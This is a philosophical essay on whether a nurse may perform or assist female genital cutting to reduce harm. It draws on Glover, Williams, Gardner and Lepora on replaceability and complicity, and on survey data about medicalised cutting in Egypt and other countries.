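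No one can measure these quantities precisely, and some people will deny that a violation of a child's rights belongs on the same scale as an infection. The calculation is still useful because it shows how much the case for helping depends on how likely the cutting is if the nurse refuses. A mother who says it will happen anyway may mean that it is certain or only likely, or she may just want to end the argument. The nurse has to estimate the chance from what the family tells her, and they have a reason to exaggerate it. The parents who come to her are probably also more worried about the dangers than most, so they may be among the easiest to dissuade.

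### The other girls

Premise 3, that nobody else will be worse off, is the hardest to defend if the nurse's help becomes known. Suppose 1,000 girls in a region undergo cutting this year, and the number falls by 5% each year. About 12,800 girls will undergo it over 20 years. If medical involvement makes the custom look respectable and the decline slows to 2% a year, the total is about 16,600. The average harm per girl would then have to fall by 23% for the region to break even. These numbers are also invented for illustration, and the result depends heavily on how far ahead one looks:

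| Years counted | Cuttings if numbers fall 5% a year | Cuttings if numbers fall 2% a year | Reduction in harm needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,000 | 9,100 | 12% |
| 20 | 12,800 | 16,600 | 23% |
| 40 | 17,400 | 27,700 | 37% |

A programme that reduced the harm of each cutting by 25% would pass this test over 20 years and fail it over 40. Whether medical involvement slows the decline is a separate question of evidence. If it has no effect, any reduction in harm is a gain for the region, and if it speeds up the decline, the gain is larger.

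The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. At the 20-year break-even point, many girls are cut somewhat more safely, while about 3,800 are cut who otherwise would not have been. These gains and losses balance in total, but the 3,800 girls are still worse off, so premise 3 is false. A nurse who relies on the replaceability argument therefore cannot simply set their losses against other girls' gains.

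A nurse might reply that her own effect on the region is too small to matter. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later, the bandits have scruples, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now noticeably harms any villager, yet the villagers are just as hungry.

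Glover concludes that a person whose contribution to a harm is too small for anyone to notice is responsible for a fraction of that harm. He calls this the *principle of divisibility*. If 100 nurses together caused the 3,800 additional cuttings, each nurse's share would be 38. Kagan (2011) later discussed such cases, in which the combined result is bad but no individual seems to make a difference, as a problem for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

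### Glover on "if I don't, someone else will"

Glover takes the excuse seriously because he thinks consequences are what matter. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, summarises his position as holding that an act is not wrong if it would really make no difference. His main example is a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical weapons because someone equally qualified would otherwise take it. But Glover points out that someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or to supervise a gas chamber, so the same reasoning would excuse almost anything.

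Without ruling out such jobs entirely, he argues that people who use the excuse usually leave out the side effects. The scientist could be doing useful research elsewhere. If he takes the job, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research, whereas a refusal on principle may do a little to discredit it. The scientist will also find it hard to campaign against work he does himself, and years of pretence may make him less honest in the rest of his life.

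A nurse's participation in cutting could influence more families than a traditional cutter's would, because her neighbours probably trust her on health. She would also find it awkward to advise some mothers against cutting while performing it for others.

The most important side effect for a custom is what Glover calls a *spiral*, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. A currency can collapse this way because each person who sells it makes others more anxious to sell. Genital cutting could decline in a similar way, because each family that stops gives its neighbours less reason to fear being the only ones to stop. A nurse who helps keep the custom going may therefore affect girls she never meets. Glover admits that nobody can say exactly where a spiral begins or how fast it will move.

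He also admits that the excuse can sometimes hold despite side effects. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other job offer might do more good than harm by accepting. The corresponding case would be a nurse who helps in secret when a girl's relatives cannot be persuaded not to have her cut. Glover accepts that an act may be right only if it stays secret, as long as such cases are rare. But a nurse could hardly count on secrecy when cutting is an occasion for gifts and celebration, and a mother who was pleased with the result would have good reason to tell her relatives.

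### What the nurse does and what the relatives do

Even if all the side effects favoured helping, some philosophers would say that the calculation leaves out that the nurse herself would be cutting the girl. Bernard Williams made the classic case for this in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). He imagines a botanist called Jim in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indians after a protest. Because Jim is a guest, the captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots the other one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty.

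A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on people's welfare, will say that Jim should obviously shoot. Williams objects to the word "obviously". He argues that utilitarianism commits people to *negative responsibility*, which holds them as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. This, he argues, leaves no room for the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". A person who gives up that idea loses his integrity, because his actions no longer express his own commitments. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams' "Against Utilitarianism"* stresses that if Jim refuses, it is Pedro who kills the captives.

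Williams nevertheless supposed that the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, as MacAskill points out. He was less willing to accept the utilitarian answer for George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare. A colleague offers George a job in a weapons laboratory and tells him that, if he refuses, a more zealous man will get it.

The nurse's choice is harder to justify than Jim's. Jim saves nineteen people completely, while the nurse at best gives one girl a lesser injury. The captives understand their situation and beg Jim to accept, whereas the person begging the nurse is the girl's mother. Jim will presumably never meet another captain, but another family may come to the nurse next month. Williams also stipulates what the captain will do, while the nurse has to guess what the relatives will do.

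Williams warned that invented examples can mislead by arbitrarily restricting a person's options. The replaceability argument does this when it is limited to two outcomes, that the nurse cuts the girl or that someone else does. It leaves out the possibility that the nurse persuades the father to object or gets the family to wait a year.

Glover has a good reply to the appeal to integrity, which is that a person who refuses to act in order to keep his own hands clean may be making other people suffer for it. He recalls the story in *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman whose only good deed was to give a beggar an onion. An angel uses the onion to pull her out of a lake of fire, but when other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away because it is *her* onion, and it breaks. Glover would admire a Jim who could not bring himself to shoot, though he would think him mistaken.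 He has less patience for a Jim who cites Williams and refuses in order to preserve his integrity, when shooting would save nineteen lives.

If the nurse refused only to preserve her own moral purity, Glover's criticism would apply to her too. But she can also refuse because the girl has a right not to be injured by her, just as the girl has a right not to be injured by the traditional cutter. The nurse must respect that right even if the cutter is ready to violate it. Glover would ask why the girl should care which of them injures her. He doubts that causing a harm is worse than knowingly allowing the same harm, and if he is right, the nurse's case for refusing is much weaker.

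The replaceability argument has real force in its most extreme version, where the cutting is certain, the other cutter is far more dangerous, nobody will ever hear of the nurse's involvement, and there is no time to try anything else. A girl who understood all this would probably choose the nurse, and it would be harsh to blame a nurse who agreed. The nurse would still have wronged the girl, just as Jim would still have killed a man. Few real requests meet all four conditions, and a nurse who decides in advance to help whenever families say they will do it anyway will help in many cases that don't meet them.

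### Why being replaceable feels like an excuse

People tend to hold someone less responsible when another person could easily have taken their place. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, tested this in three online experiments with 100 participants each. In each experiment, half the participants read about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. The other half read about a machine that needs one gear of each colour. The ship or machine was always a success, and participants rated each contributor's responsibility from 0 to 100.

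In the first experiment, all contributors played an equal part, but each had between zero and three possible replacements. Responsibility ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, with the largest drop between having none and having one. Wu and Gerstenberg's statistical model of the ratings of craftspeople gives a score of about 88 to someone irreplaceable and about 60 to someone whose replacement was certain. However, 18 of the 50 participants who judged craftspeople were better described by a model in which equal contributions earn equal responsibility.

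The second experiment varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson with four readily available replacements received an average rating of 63, compared with 70 when all four were busy. In the third experiment, participants also learned how busy the contributor had been. Replaceability again lowered the ratings, but the contributor's own availability had no clear effect on judgements of craftspeople.

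Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for blame, although they tested only good outcomes. They cite an experiment by Falk and Szech in which more people were willing to let a mouse die for money when trading in a market than when deciding alone. However, their own experiments measured causal responsibility, which participants could assign even to gears. These results help explain why a nurse might feel less guilty if a traditional cutter lives nearby, but they cannot show that she would be less guilty. Participants still gave a fully replaceable craftsperson about two-thirds as much responsibility as an irreplaceable one.

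Their model also brings out a problem for the replaceability argument. It calculates the chance that at least one replacement would have stepped in:

replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each *p* is the chance that one replacement would have agreed. If a village has two other possible cutters, each with a 45% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.55 × 0.55, or about 70%. If a third person becomes just as willing, that chance rises to about 83%. A nurse who agrees because she is replaceable therefore makes the next nurse more replaceable. If every health worker in a district reasoned this way, each could truthfully say that someone else would do it, partly because the others had reasoned the same way.

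### Who makes the premise true

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought the force of an argument could depend on who was giving it. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), he discusses the British government's 1988 decision to cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Its defenders said that inequality is justified when it helps the worst off, and that talented people produce more when they keep more of their pay, which benefits the poor. Cohen did not dispute the factual claim, but he objected that talented people make it true themselves by choosing to work less hard at the higher rate. The poor need the inequality, he argued, only because of "a constraint that they [the rich] could remove".

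Cohen compared this with a kidnapper's argument that children should be with their parents, and this child will be returned only if her parents pay, so they should pay. A friend of the family could sensibly offer this argument, but it is badly wrong for the kidnapper to offer it, because he is the reason the child is not at home. Crooked Timber's *Justice for We but Not for Me* (2009) adds that paying a ransom may be prudent, and that always paying might even be a prudent policy, though perhaps it should not be advertised. Even so, the kidnapper cannot claim that justice entitles him to the money.

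A grandmother who tells the nurse "if you won't do it, I'll take her to someone worse" is in the kidnapper's position. She may be telling the truth, and the nurse has to take the threat into account. But the grandmother cannot use it to show that the nurse owes her anything, because she could remove the danger by changing her mind.

A mother who cannot stop her relatives is like the parent of a kidnapped child. She did not create the danger, so she can ask for help in good faith, and the nurse should hear her request differently from the same request made by the relatives. But her innocence does not settle whether the nurse may do what she asks. Parents who pay a ransom usually give up their own money to get their child back unharmed, whereas the procedure the mother requests would injure the child she is trying to protect.

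It can also be hard to tell which position a mother is in. Some mothers give in to a grandmother, while others share responsibility for a decision they describe as the family's. A nurse could learn something by asking whether the mother would like help changing her relatives' minds, since a mother who wants the cutting stopped has good reason to accept.

The relatives may say that they are trapped too, because the neighbours will shun an uncut girl. Each family can truthfully say this about the others, even though together they create the pressure. Cohen observed that the further back one traces a constraint, the more often one finds that human choices closed off the alternatives. No single family can remove this constraint as easily as a kidnapper can release a child, which makes each family less blameworthy. But the constraint still comes from people's choices, and the nurse's answer may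 affect those choices.

### "If you do it, do it gently"

One more route to permission starts from something that almost everyone accepts. If relatives are going to have a girl cut, they should at least avoid killing her. It may seem to follow that they ought to have her cut safely, and that a nurse may therefore do it. A puzzle that the philosopher James William Forrester published in 1984 shows why this does not follow. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets it out, deontic logic being the logic of obligation and permission:

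1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does in fact murder Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. If Smith murders Jones gently, he murders Jones.
6. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

The conclusion contradicts the first line, although every step looks reasonable. Forrester suspected the move from line 5 to line 6, which relies on a rule that if doing one thing involves doing another, a duty to do the first implies a duty to do the second. Joaquin also rejects that move, arguing that duties attach to instructions, such as "Smith, do this", and that a fact about what gentle murders involve cannot produce a new instruction. Logicians have proposed many other solutions without agreeing on one, but they are all trying to avoid the conclusion, since nobody thinks Smith's determination to kill Jones gives him a duty to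 do it.

Logicians call a duty like the one in line 2 a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, because it applies only when someone is going to break another duty. It ranks the ways of doing wrong without permitting any of them. Relatives who insist on cutting a girl ought to choose the least dangerous way, but they still ought not to cut her.

The nurse's case has a further gap. Smith has a duty to be gentle only because he is about to murder Jones, but the nurse will not cut anyone unless she agrees to the mother's request. Until she agrees, "if you cut her, do it safely" gives her no reason to cut the girl, just as "if you murder Jones, do it gently" gives a passer-by no reason to take over from Smith. A mother who cannot prevent the cutting may well have a duty to look for the safest person to do it, but the nurse would still need her own reason to do it.

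## When does reducing the harm of an act make the helper complicit in it?

A nurse who expects her help to leave the girl better off still has to ask whether giving it would make her complicit. *Complicity* means blameworthy involvement in a wrong committed mainly by someone else. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) gives the example of someone who lends a burglar the tools to break into a house that the burglar would have got into anyway. The loan leaves the owner no worse off, so comparing outcomes gives no reason to object to it, yet most people would say that the lender bears some blame.

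### Taking part in what would have happened anyway

Gardner, a legal philosopher, starts from a remark by Solzhenitsyn that a courageous man may have to let the lie dominate the world, "but not through me". On this view, people should prevent wrongs where they can and take no part in those they cannot prevent. Gardner finds the second requirement puzzling, because he does not see how a wrong could come through someone who made no difference to it.

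He concludes that it can't. *Principals* commit a wrong themselves, and *accomplices* contribute to it. Both make a difference to the world, but accomplices do so through principals. A parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food has killed her. If the parent instead fails to stop somebody from poisoning her, the poisoner is the killer and the parent is at most an accomplice.

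Gardner requires that the help actually contribute to the wrong. The burglar's friend meets this requirement if the burglar uses the tools, even though the burglar did not need them and would otherwise have committed a slightly different burglary. If the burglar never takes them out of the bag, the friend only attempted to assist. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, gives an example of contributing without making a difference. A measure needs three votes and gets four. It would have passed without any one of the four voters, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of them helped to pass it.

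Gardner uses the same idea against the arms dealer who says that somebody else would have sold the weapons, which is the simplest form of the replaceability argument. The dealer makes his own sales and prevents those his rivals would have made. Gardner argues that he cannot treat the two as cancelling out, because he has to answer for his own sales in a way that he does not answer for theirs. Preventing his rivals' sales could justify his own only if he sold the weapons for that purpose, and he plainly didn't.

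A nurse who performs genital cutting might pass this test. The doctors described in *Medicalization of female genital cutting in Malaysia* believed they were sparing girls the risks of traditional practitioners, which is the right kind of reason. But Kimani and Shell-Duncan report that safety is only one of the motives behind medicalisation, in which health workers do the cutting. A nurse who cuts for the fee cannot defend herself by pointing to the traditional cutter's poor hygiene, even if the girl avoids an infection. And a nurse who cuts only to prevent something worse still has to show that this reason is good enough.

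### How much a helper is to blame

The most detailed theory of complicity comes from Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book, they define complicity as a secondary contribution that helps cause, or could help cause, a wrong that someone else commits. In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (2024), Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues set out the minimum conditions for complicity. The helper must act voluntarily, and she must know, or be at fault for not knowing, both that she is contributing and that what she contributes to is wrong. She need not want the wrong to happen.

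Above that minimum, complicity comes in degrees. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a guide to the book, the two combine four factors in a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

- **Responsibility** is how freely the helper acts and how much she knows.
- **Badness** is how wrong the main act is.
- **Contribution** depends on how essential the help is, how close it comes to the act, whether the helper could reverse it, and whether she had a hand in the planning.
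- **Shared purpose** is how far she has taken on the wrongdoer's aims as her own.

A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal to the robbery, but she has no real choice, so her responsibility is zero and therefore so is her blame. A helper who hates the act but assists knowingly and freely still gets some blame from the first half of the formula.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how this differs from counting harm. Suppose a traditional cutter's work scores 10 for badness, but would score 7 if a nurse supplied clean instruments. The nurse acts freely, does not share the family's purpose, and makes a contribution of 0.3. Her blame is then 1 × 7 × 0.3, or 2.1. If she had not helped, her contribution and therefore her blame would have been zero. Her help lowers the badness of what happens to the girl from 10 to 7, but raises her own blame from 0 to 2.1.

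So the formula cannot determine whether the nurse should help, and Lepora and Goodin do not think it can. They hold that complicity is always *pro tanto* blameworthy, meaning that it counts against a person but other considerations may outweigh it. Supplying a warlord may be a lesser evil than letting people starve, but they insist it is still an evil. Stanbury and colleagues explain that a complicit doctor has to justify her involvement, and that how she responds to the situation affects whether she is to blame overall.

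The formula is also more useful as a list of things to ask about than as a calculation. Taken literally, it adds the same amount for wholeheartedly sharing in a petty theft as in a murder, because its second half leaves out how bad the act is.

### Three nurses

Mellema (2016) holds in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* that contributing to an act in a way that makes someone an accomplice is always blameworthy. He distinguishes between enabling, facilitating and condoning another person's harm. In 2020 the philosophers Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino applied these as tests to needle exchanges and to supervised injection sites, where people take illegal drugs with staff present.

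Krieger (2026), in *An ethical defense of safer supply*, uses a murder to illustrate the tests. Someone who sells the murderer a gun *enables* the killing by providing a key ingredient, even if the murderer could have used a kitchen knife. Telling the murderer where to find the victim *facilitates* the killing by making it more likely. Urging the murderer on *condones* it.

Kirschenheiter and Corvino considered three forms of complicity and found none in injection sites or syringe exchanges. They argued that a safe room or a clean syringe is not a key ingredient in the harms of injecting, and that providing one is more like selling a murderer a baseball cap. They cited studies in which these services did not increase drug use, and concluded that the services do not facilitate it. They also thought staff could remain neutral about drug use rather than approve of it.

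Krieger rejects the first two verdicts. If a man overdoses using a syringe from an exchange, the syringe clearly played a key part in the overdose, even if he might otherwise have used something else. Krieger still supports such services on the ground that the drug use they assist is not immoral, so they are not complicit in a wrong. Someone who thinks that cutting a seven-year-old wrongs the child cannot use that defence.

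The two sides seem to have different harms in mind. A clean syringe helps prevent HIV infection, but it contributes to the injection and any overdose that follows. The same distinction matters for nurses who want to protect a girl, whether they cut her themselves, give her family clean instruments, or treat her bleeding afterwards.

| | Enabling | Facilitating | Condoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cuts the girl** | More than enabling, since she does it herself | Yes, unless the cutting was certain anyway | Very hard to avoid |
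| **Supplies clean instruments** | Yes for the cutting, no for infection | Only if the family might otherwise have held back | Disputed |
| **Treats the bleeding** | No | Not this cutting, but perhaps a later one | No, unless her silence suggests approval |

The tests hardly fit the nurse who cuts, because Mellema meant them for people who contribute to harm that somebody else causes. Gardner notes that a person cannot commit some acts, such as killing and torturing, through another responsible person. A client who hires a hitman causes the death, but the hitman is the killer. Cutting a girl is the same kind of act. Once the nurse agrees to do it, she is the principal, and the relatives who came to her are in the client's position. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, they may all be *co-principals*, who carry out a shared plan and each bear full responsibility for it.

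Calling this nurse complicit therefore understates her part, and the difference matters in practice. *Refusing to Treat Sexual Dysfunction in Sex Offenders* observes that conventional medical ethics, at least in some cases, treats complicity in a wrong as less serious than committing it, though the article doubts that the difference should be so large. A nurse who does the cutting cannot claim any reduction in blame on this basis, because she commits the act herself.

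The supplier of clean instruments is the hardest to judge. She enables the cutting in Mellema's sense, even if the relatives had other instruments at home. She also facilitates it if her offer eases a fear of infection that was stopping them. The studies of injection sites don't help here because they measured how much people used drugs, and an offer of safety may affect a family's decision about a daughter quite differently.

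The nurse could try to avoid condoning the cutting by telling the mother plainly that it is wrong. Donohue (2021), in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity*, doubts that words are enough. In one example, Betsy drives Adam to a bank so that he can rob it. Even if she has told him that robbery is wrong, by driving him she treats the robbery as permissible, and so conveys that it is. The nurse might reply that she treats the cutting only as likely, which is how many people understand a needle exchange. The reply is fair, but her profession weakens it. Critics cited in *Exploring support for medicalized female genital mutilation/cutting* argue that respected health workers imply approval of cutting when they perform it, and supplying instruments from a clinic could give a milder impression of approval.

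The nurse who treats the bleeding is not complicit in that injury, because the cutting was over before she became involved. Public Health Post's *Moralism, Public Health, and Supervised Injection Facilities* makes the same point about naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Giving it is a rescue, which does not enable or condone what happened beforehand.

The nurse's position changes if the family arranges beforehand for her to wait in the next room, because relatives who might have hesitated could go ahead knowing she is nearby. Lepora and Millum argue in *The Tortured Patient* (2011) that a doctor who agrees to attend a waterboarding session is complicit even if she never intervenes, since others can reasonably take her presence as an endorsement.

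The nurse might also become involved in a later cutting by saying nothing about this one. Lepora and Goodin hold that silence about a wrong is not complicity in itself, but becomes complicity if it encourages the wrongdoer to act again. Donohue goes further, holding that a person can be complicit through silence even when speaking up would have changed nothing. If either view is right, the nurse has reason to talk to the family about the girl's younger sister while treating the girl.

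### The tortured patient

Some doctors face a harsher version of the nurse's choice when a government that tortures prisoners asks them to treat those prisoners, who may badly need care. Medical codes forbid doctors to take any part in torture but also tell them to act in their patients' interests. Lepora and Millum cite evidence that medical personnel were involved in at least 40% of reported torture cases. They assume that the torture is wrong but argue that a doctor should sometimes be complicit in it for the prisoner's sake.

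Lepora and Millum ask the doctor to weigh the consequences for everyone affected, the prisoner's wishes, and how complicit she would be. In one of their cases, guards have beaten a prisoner so severely that he may die. The doctor expects them to torture him again if she treats him and he recovers. Lepora and Millum think nobody can say what she should do until she finds out what he wants, because only he can decide whether survival is worth more torture.

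If a torture victim asks for treatment, the doctor who treats him does exactly what the torturers want. But she does it because he asked, and would have refused the torturers if he had said no, so she shares none of their purpose and her complicity is low. A doctor who gives the same treatment because it is her job shares part of their aim, even if she never wanted anyone tortured, because she can earn her pay only by intentionally helping the torturers.

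Doctors who accept some complicity should still keep it as small as they can. Suppose torturers want a certificate of a prisoner's health, and the prisoner has a heart condition that could kill him under torture. If the prisoner wants above all to stay alive, Lepora and Millum think the doctor should report the heart condition and leave out anything else the torturers could exploit, such as the prisoner's fears.

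Their example closest to the mother's request is a state that punishes people by amputation. They think the victim is surely better off if a surgeon operates under anaesthetic than if an untrained official does it in a public square. This example is hard to reconcile with their claim that a complicit person does not commit the wrong herself, because the surgeon is the one who removes the limb. Still, it is hard to tell a man begging for the surgeon that he must have the official instead.

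When an adult prisoner sentenced to amputation asks for a surgeon to perform it, his request does not make the punishment just, but he gives up much of his own complaint against the surgeon. A girl of seven cannot give up hers, and the relatives who usually decide for her are the ones who want her cut. Letting them consent on her behalf would be like letting the court that ordered the amputation sign the prisoner's consent form. A mother who is trying to stop them has a better claim to speak for her daughter, although she too would be authorising an injury.

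Lepora and Millum have a rule for patients whose wishes are unknown. If a prisoner is unconscious, the doctor should act in his presumed best medical interests and ask him what he wants when he wakes up. This rule firmly supports a nurse who treats a girl's bleeding. It gives much less support to a nurse who cuts her, because reviving a man addresses a danger he is already in, whereas cutting a girl gives her a new injury to prevent a worse one. The prisoner can also correct the doctor's guess once he is awake, but the girl may need ten years to form a settled view, and by then nobody can reverse the cutting.

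A seven-year-old, unlike an unconscious person, may be frightened, say no, and struggle. Her refusal lacks the authority of an adult's, but a nurse who says she is acting for the girl's sake can hardly treat it as irrelevant.

The wider consequences also differ. Lepora and Millum tell doctors to consider whether refusing would make torture less likely. They expect that effect to be speculative in many cases, and then the patient's immediate needs should come first. A nurse usually has more influence over a family than a prison doctor has over a government, and the mother may have come to the nurse because she respects her opinion.

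Lepora and Millum would also keep the absolute prohibitions in the medical codes, because they clearly condemn torture and doctors who ought to refuse can cite them. But they want enforcement to take account of the circumstances of each case. A similar rule against cutting could help a nurse whose neighbours are pressing her to do it, since it is easier to say she is not allowed to than to tell them she thinks they are wrong.

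### Working for the child or for the parents

The contrast between the two prison doctors suggests a way to tell whom a nurse is serving. If the father changes his mind on the morning of the cutting but the grandmother still insists, a nurse who agreed to cut for the girl's sake would put her instruments away and support him, whereas a nurse working for the family would wait for the adults to settle it and then do as they asked.

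Whom the nurse serves matters a good deal to how we judge her. If she serves the girl, she shares less of the relatives' purpose and will look until the last moment for a way to avoid the cutting, which could make a practical difference. But her loyalty does not reduce her causal contribution. A nurse who cuts still shares some of the relatives' purpose, however devoted she is to the girl, because she has to intend the cutting as her means of preventing a worse one. A nurse who treats bleeding need not intend any part of the cutting.

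Many nurses will feel obligated to both the girl and her parents. Kimani and Shell-Duncan point out that concerns about dual loyalty arise even when health professionals join efforts to end cutting. A nurse who sides too openly with the child may lose the parents' trust and never see the child again. That is a good reason to be tactful, but the girl is still the patient.

### Clean hands at a child's expense

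None of this answers Glover's complaint about people who avoid taking part in wrongdoing while somebody else suffers as a result. Williams discussed this kind of charge in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. Buth and colleagues (2018), in *He who helps the guilty, shares the crime*, use the term *moral narcissism* for a similar danger in humanitarian organisations, which often have to work alongside people responsible for serious wrongs. According to the commentary *Moral narcissism and moral complicity in global health and humanitarian aid*, it begins where a proper concern for one's own integrity becomes self-indulgence.

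Lepora and Millum also argue that a doctor who refuses to help on grounds of integrity has to show that complicity in torture would damage her integrity more than abandoning a patient would. Saying that torture violates her deepest values isn't enough, because a colleague who hates torture just as much may decide that those values require her to help. Even if the doctor can show that complicity would do more damage, they think integrity is only one consideration among several.

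The nurse can again appeal to the girl's right not to be injured by her, and Katz suggests another reason that concerns the girl. He argues that knowingly contributing to a wrong can show disrespect for its victims, in addition to any harm it does. He imagines a shop assistant who sells a knife to a man who seems to be planning a stabbing spree, and who later meets one of the victims. The assistant may say that he cared about the victims all along, but selling the knife suggests that he cared less than he should have.

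But a similar meeting could embarrass a nurse who refused. At twenty, the girl might ask why the one person in the village who knew how to prevent an infection had not helped. The nurse would have a respectable answer if she could truthfully say that she had argued with the family for weeks, found an uncle to take the girl's side, and treated her the night it happened.

Gardner shows that someone can take the charge of squeamishness seriously and still usually refuse to take part. He sympathises with *agent-neutralists*, who hold that, other things being equal, people should care no more about avoiding their own wrongs than about preventing other people's. On that view, refusing just to keep one's own hands clean is squeamish. But other things are seldom equal, because people can generally prevent their own wrongs more reliably than anyone else's. The nurse can be sure that she will not cut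 the girl herself, but she can only estimate what the relatives will do.

This reasoning fails in the rare case where the nurse does know what they will do and could make it much less dangerous. If she still refuses, she can justify her refusal only by the girl's right, and Gardner's agent-neutralist will think she has made the wrong choice.

The charge of self-indulgence is most convincing against a nurse who refuses and then gives the girl no further thought. It can also apply to a nurse who agrees, since someone who takes pride in being tough enough to do what others won't may stop looking for ways to keep the girl from being cut at all.

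## What happened when health workers took over genital cutting?

A nurse who cuts a girl to spare her something worse assumes that she will do less damage than a traditional cutter would, and that her involvement will not keep the custom going for other girls. Researchers have been able to look for evidence on both assumptions because health workers in several countries have been cutting girls for decades. UN News' *One in four female genital mutilation cases now carried out by health* (2025) gives WHO's estimate that health workers had cut 52 million girls and women as of 2020, about a quarter of all cases.

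### Where health workers do the cutting

Most of what anyone knows about the scale comes from household surveys that ask women who cut them and who cut their daughters. Shell-Duncan, Njue and Moore (2018), in *Trends in medicalisation of female genital mutilation/cutting*, examined such surveys from 25 countries. Kimani and Shell-Duncan tabulate the results for women aged 15 to 49:

| Country | Women who have undergone cutting | Share cut by health workers | Number cut by health workers |
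|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 21.5 million | 38% | 8.2 million |
| Sudan | 7.6 million | 67% | 5.1 million |
| Nigeria | 9.8 million | 13% | 1.2 million |
| Guinea | 2.4 million | 15% | 0.4 million |
| Kenya | 2.3 million | 15% | 0.3 million |
| All 25 countries | 61.1 million | 26% | 16.0 million |

Outside Egypt and Sudan, health workers did fewer than one in ten cuttings, so the global figure of a quarter mostly reflects those two countries. WHO's estimate of 52 million girls and women cut by health workers may come from applying the survey rate to the world total, since it is 26% of 200 million, the usual estimate at the time of all girls and women living with cutting. That could make it less reliable, because the surveys did not cover Indonesia, which has a very large population and no nationally representative data on adult women.

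Medicalisation is rising in most places where it is common. In eight of the 25 countries, health workers had done at least 10% of the cutting among daughters, and in all of these except Nigeria, their share was higher among daughters than among their mothers.

The surveys rely on families to report who did the cutting. Kimani and Shell-Duncan warn that parents may mistake apprentices and untrained clinic staff for professionals. Elnakib, Sallab and colleagues (2025), in *Medicalization of female genital mutilation in Egypt*, quote an official of the doctors' syndicate who doubts the Egyptian figures for this reason. Families in his home region of Sohag had told him that a doctor cut their daughters. When he asked whether this doctor had a clinic, they said they knew only that he came in the middle of the month, when the moon was full.

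### Egypt after the 1994 order

In 1994 Egypt's Ministry of Health ordered state hospitals to set aside one day a week for trained doctors to cut girls. *Debating medicalization of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting (FGM/C)* (Leye, Van Eekert and colleagues, 2019) reports that the minister expected this to reduce complications and eventually end the practice. Women's rights and health campaigners called the order a government endorsement of cutting. After a girl died while being cut in a hospital in 1995, the government reversed the policy, first in state hospitals and later in private ones.

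The reversal left a large exception, because doctors could still cut a girl if they judged it medically necessary. In 1997 the Supreme Administrative Court upheld both the ban and the exception. The government did not remove the exception until 2007, and it made cutting a crime in 2008. Among those who had been cut by the time of the 2014 survey, health workers had done the cutting for 38% of the women and 82% of the daughters.

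Kimani and Shell-Duncan think the rise is probably linked to the old policy. But the order cannot have started it, because Leye and colleagues put the health workers' share at 55% of girls in 1995, and many of those girls had presumably been cut before the order existed. Egyptian families were already taking their daughters to doctors for cutting. The government first took part in the practice, then for more than a decade banned it only in part.

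Over the same period, cutting itself became less common:

| Survey year | Girls aged 15 to 19 who had undergone cutting | Share of daughters' cutting done by health workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 98% | 55% |
| 2008 | 94% | 77% |
| 2014 | 88% | 82% |
| 2021 | 67% | 83% |

Elnakib and colleagues warn that medicalisation may interrupt or reverse this decline. Their figures don't show that happening so far, since the rate fell fastest when doctors already did most of the cutting. But the figures can't rule out that doctors slowed the decline, because they don't show what the rate would have been without them. Among teenagers in 2021, it might have been 50% or 80%.

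The law could instead explain the decline, since the girls who were 15 to 19 in 2021 were small children when Egypt criminalised cutting. Families may also have become more careful about what they tell interviewers, and some parents in the Egyptian study wondered whether the custom was fading or only continuing in secret.

Regional figures make it even harder to tell whether health workers sustain the custom or help to end it. In Aswan, in the south, 44% of daughters under eighteen had been cut by 2021, and health workers had done 94% of the cutting. In Gharbia, in the Nile Delta, health workers had also done most of the cutting, at 66%, but only 3.4% of daughters had been cut. In South Sinai, 15% of daughters had been cut, and health workers were responsible for only 15% of those cases.

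### Smaller cuts and larger ones

Whether a health worker makes the injury smaller seems to depend on the customary form she is replacing. Where that form is infibulation, the injury can be made much less severe. Leye and colleagues describe a shift in Somaliland from infibulation towards a lesser form known locally as *sunna*, along with greater use of facilities whose staff have some medical training. In Nigeria, nurses who had learned about the complications tended to make only a nick, which satisfied the parents. Kimani and Shell-Duncan report that health workers in Kenya also promoted nicking, partly because it was less likely to draw attention.

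In the limited data from the larger set of countries, nicking is also becoming more common where medicalisation is spreading. Kimani and Shell-Duncan say it is unclear whether health workers caused the change. Parents who have come to fear complications may want both a nurse and a smaller cut, and some might have got the smaller cut from a traditional practitioner by asking for it.

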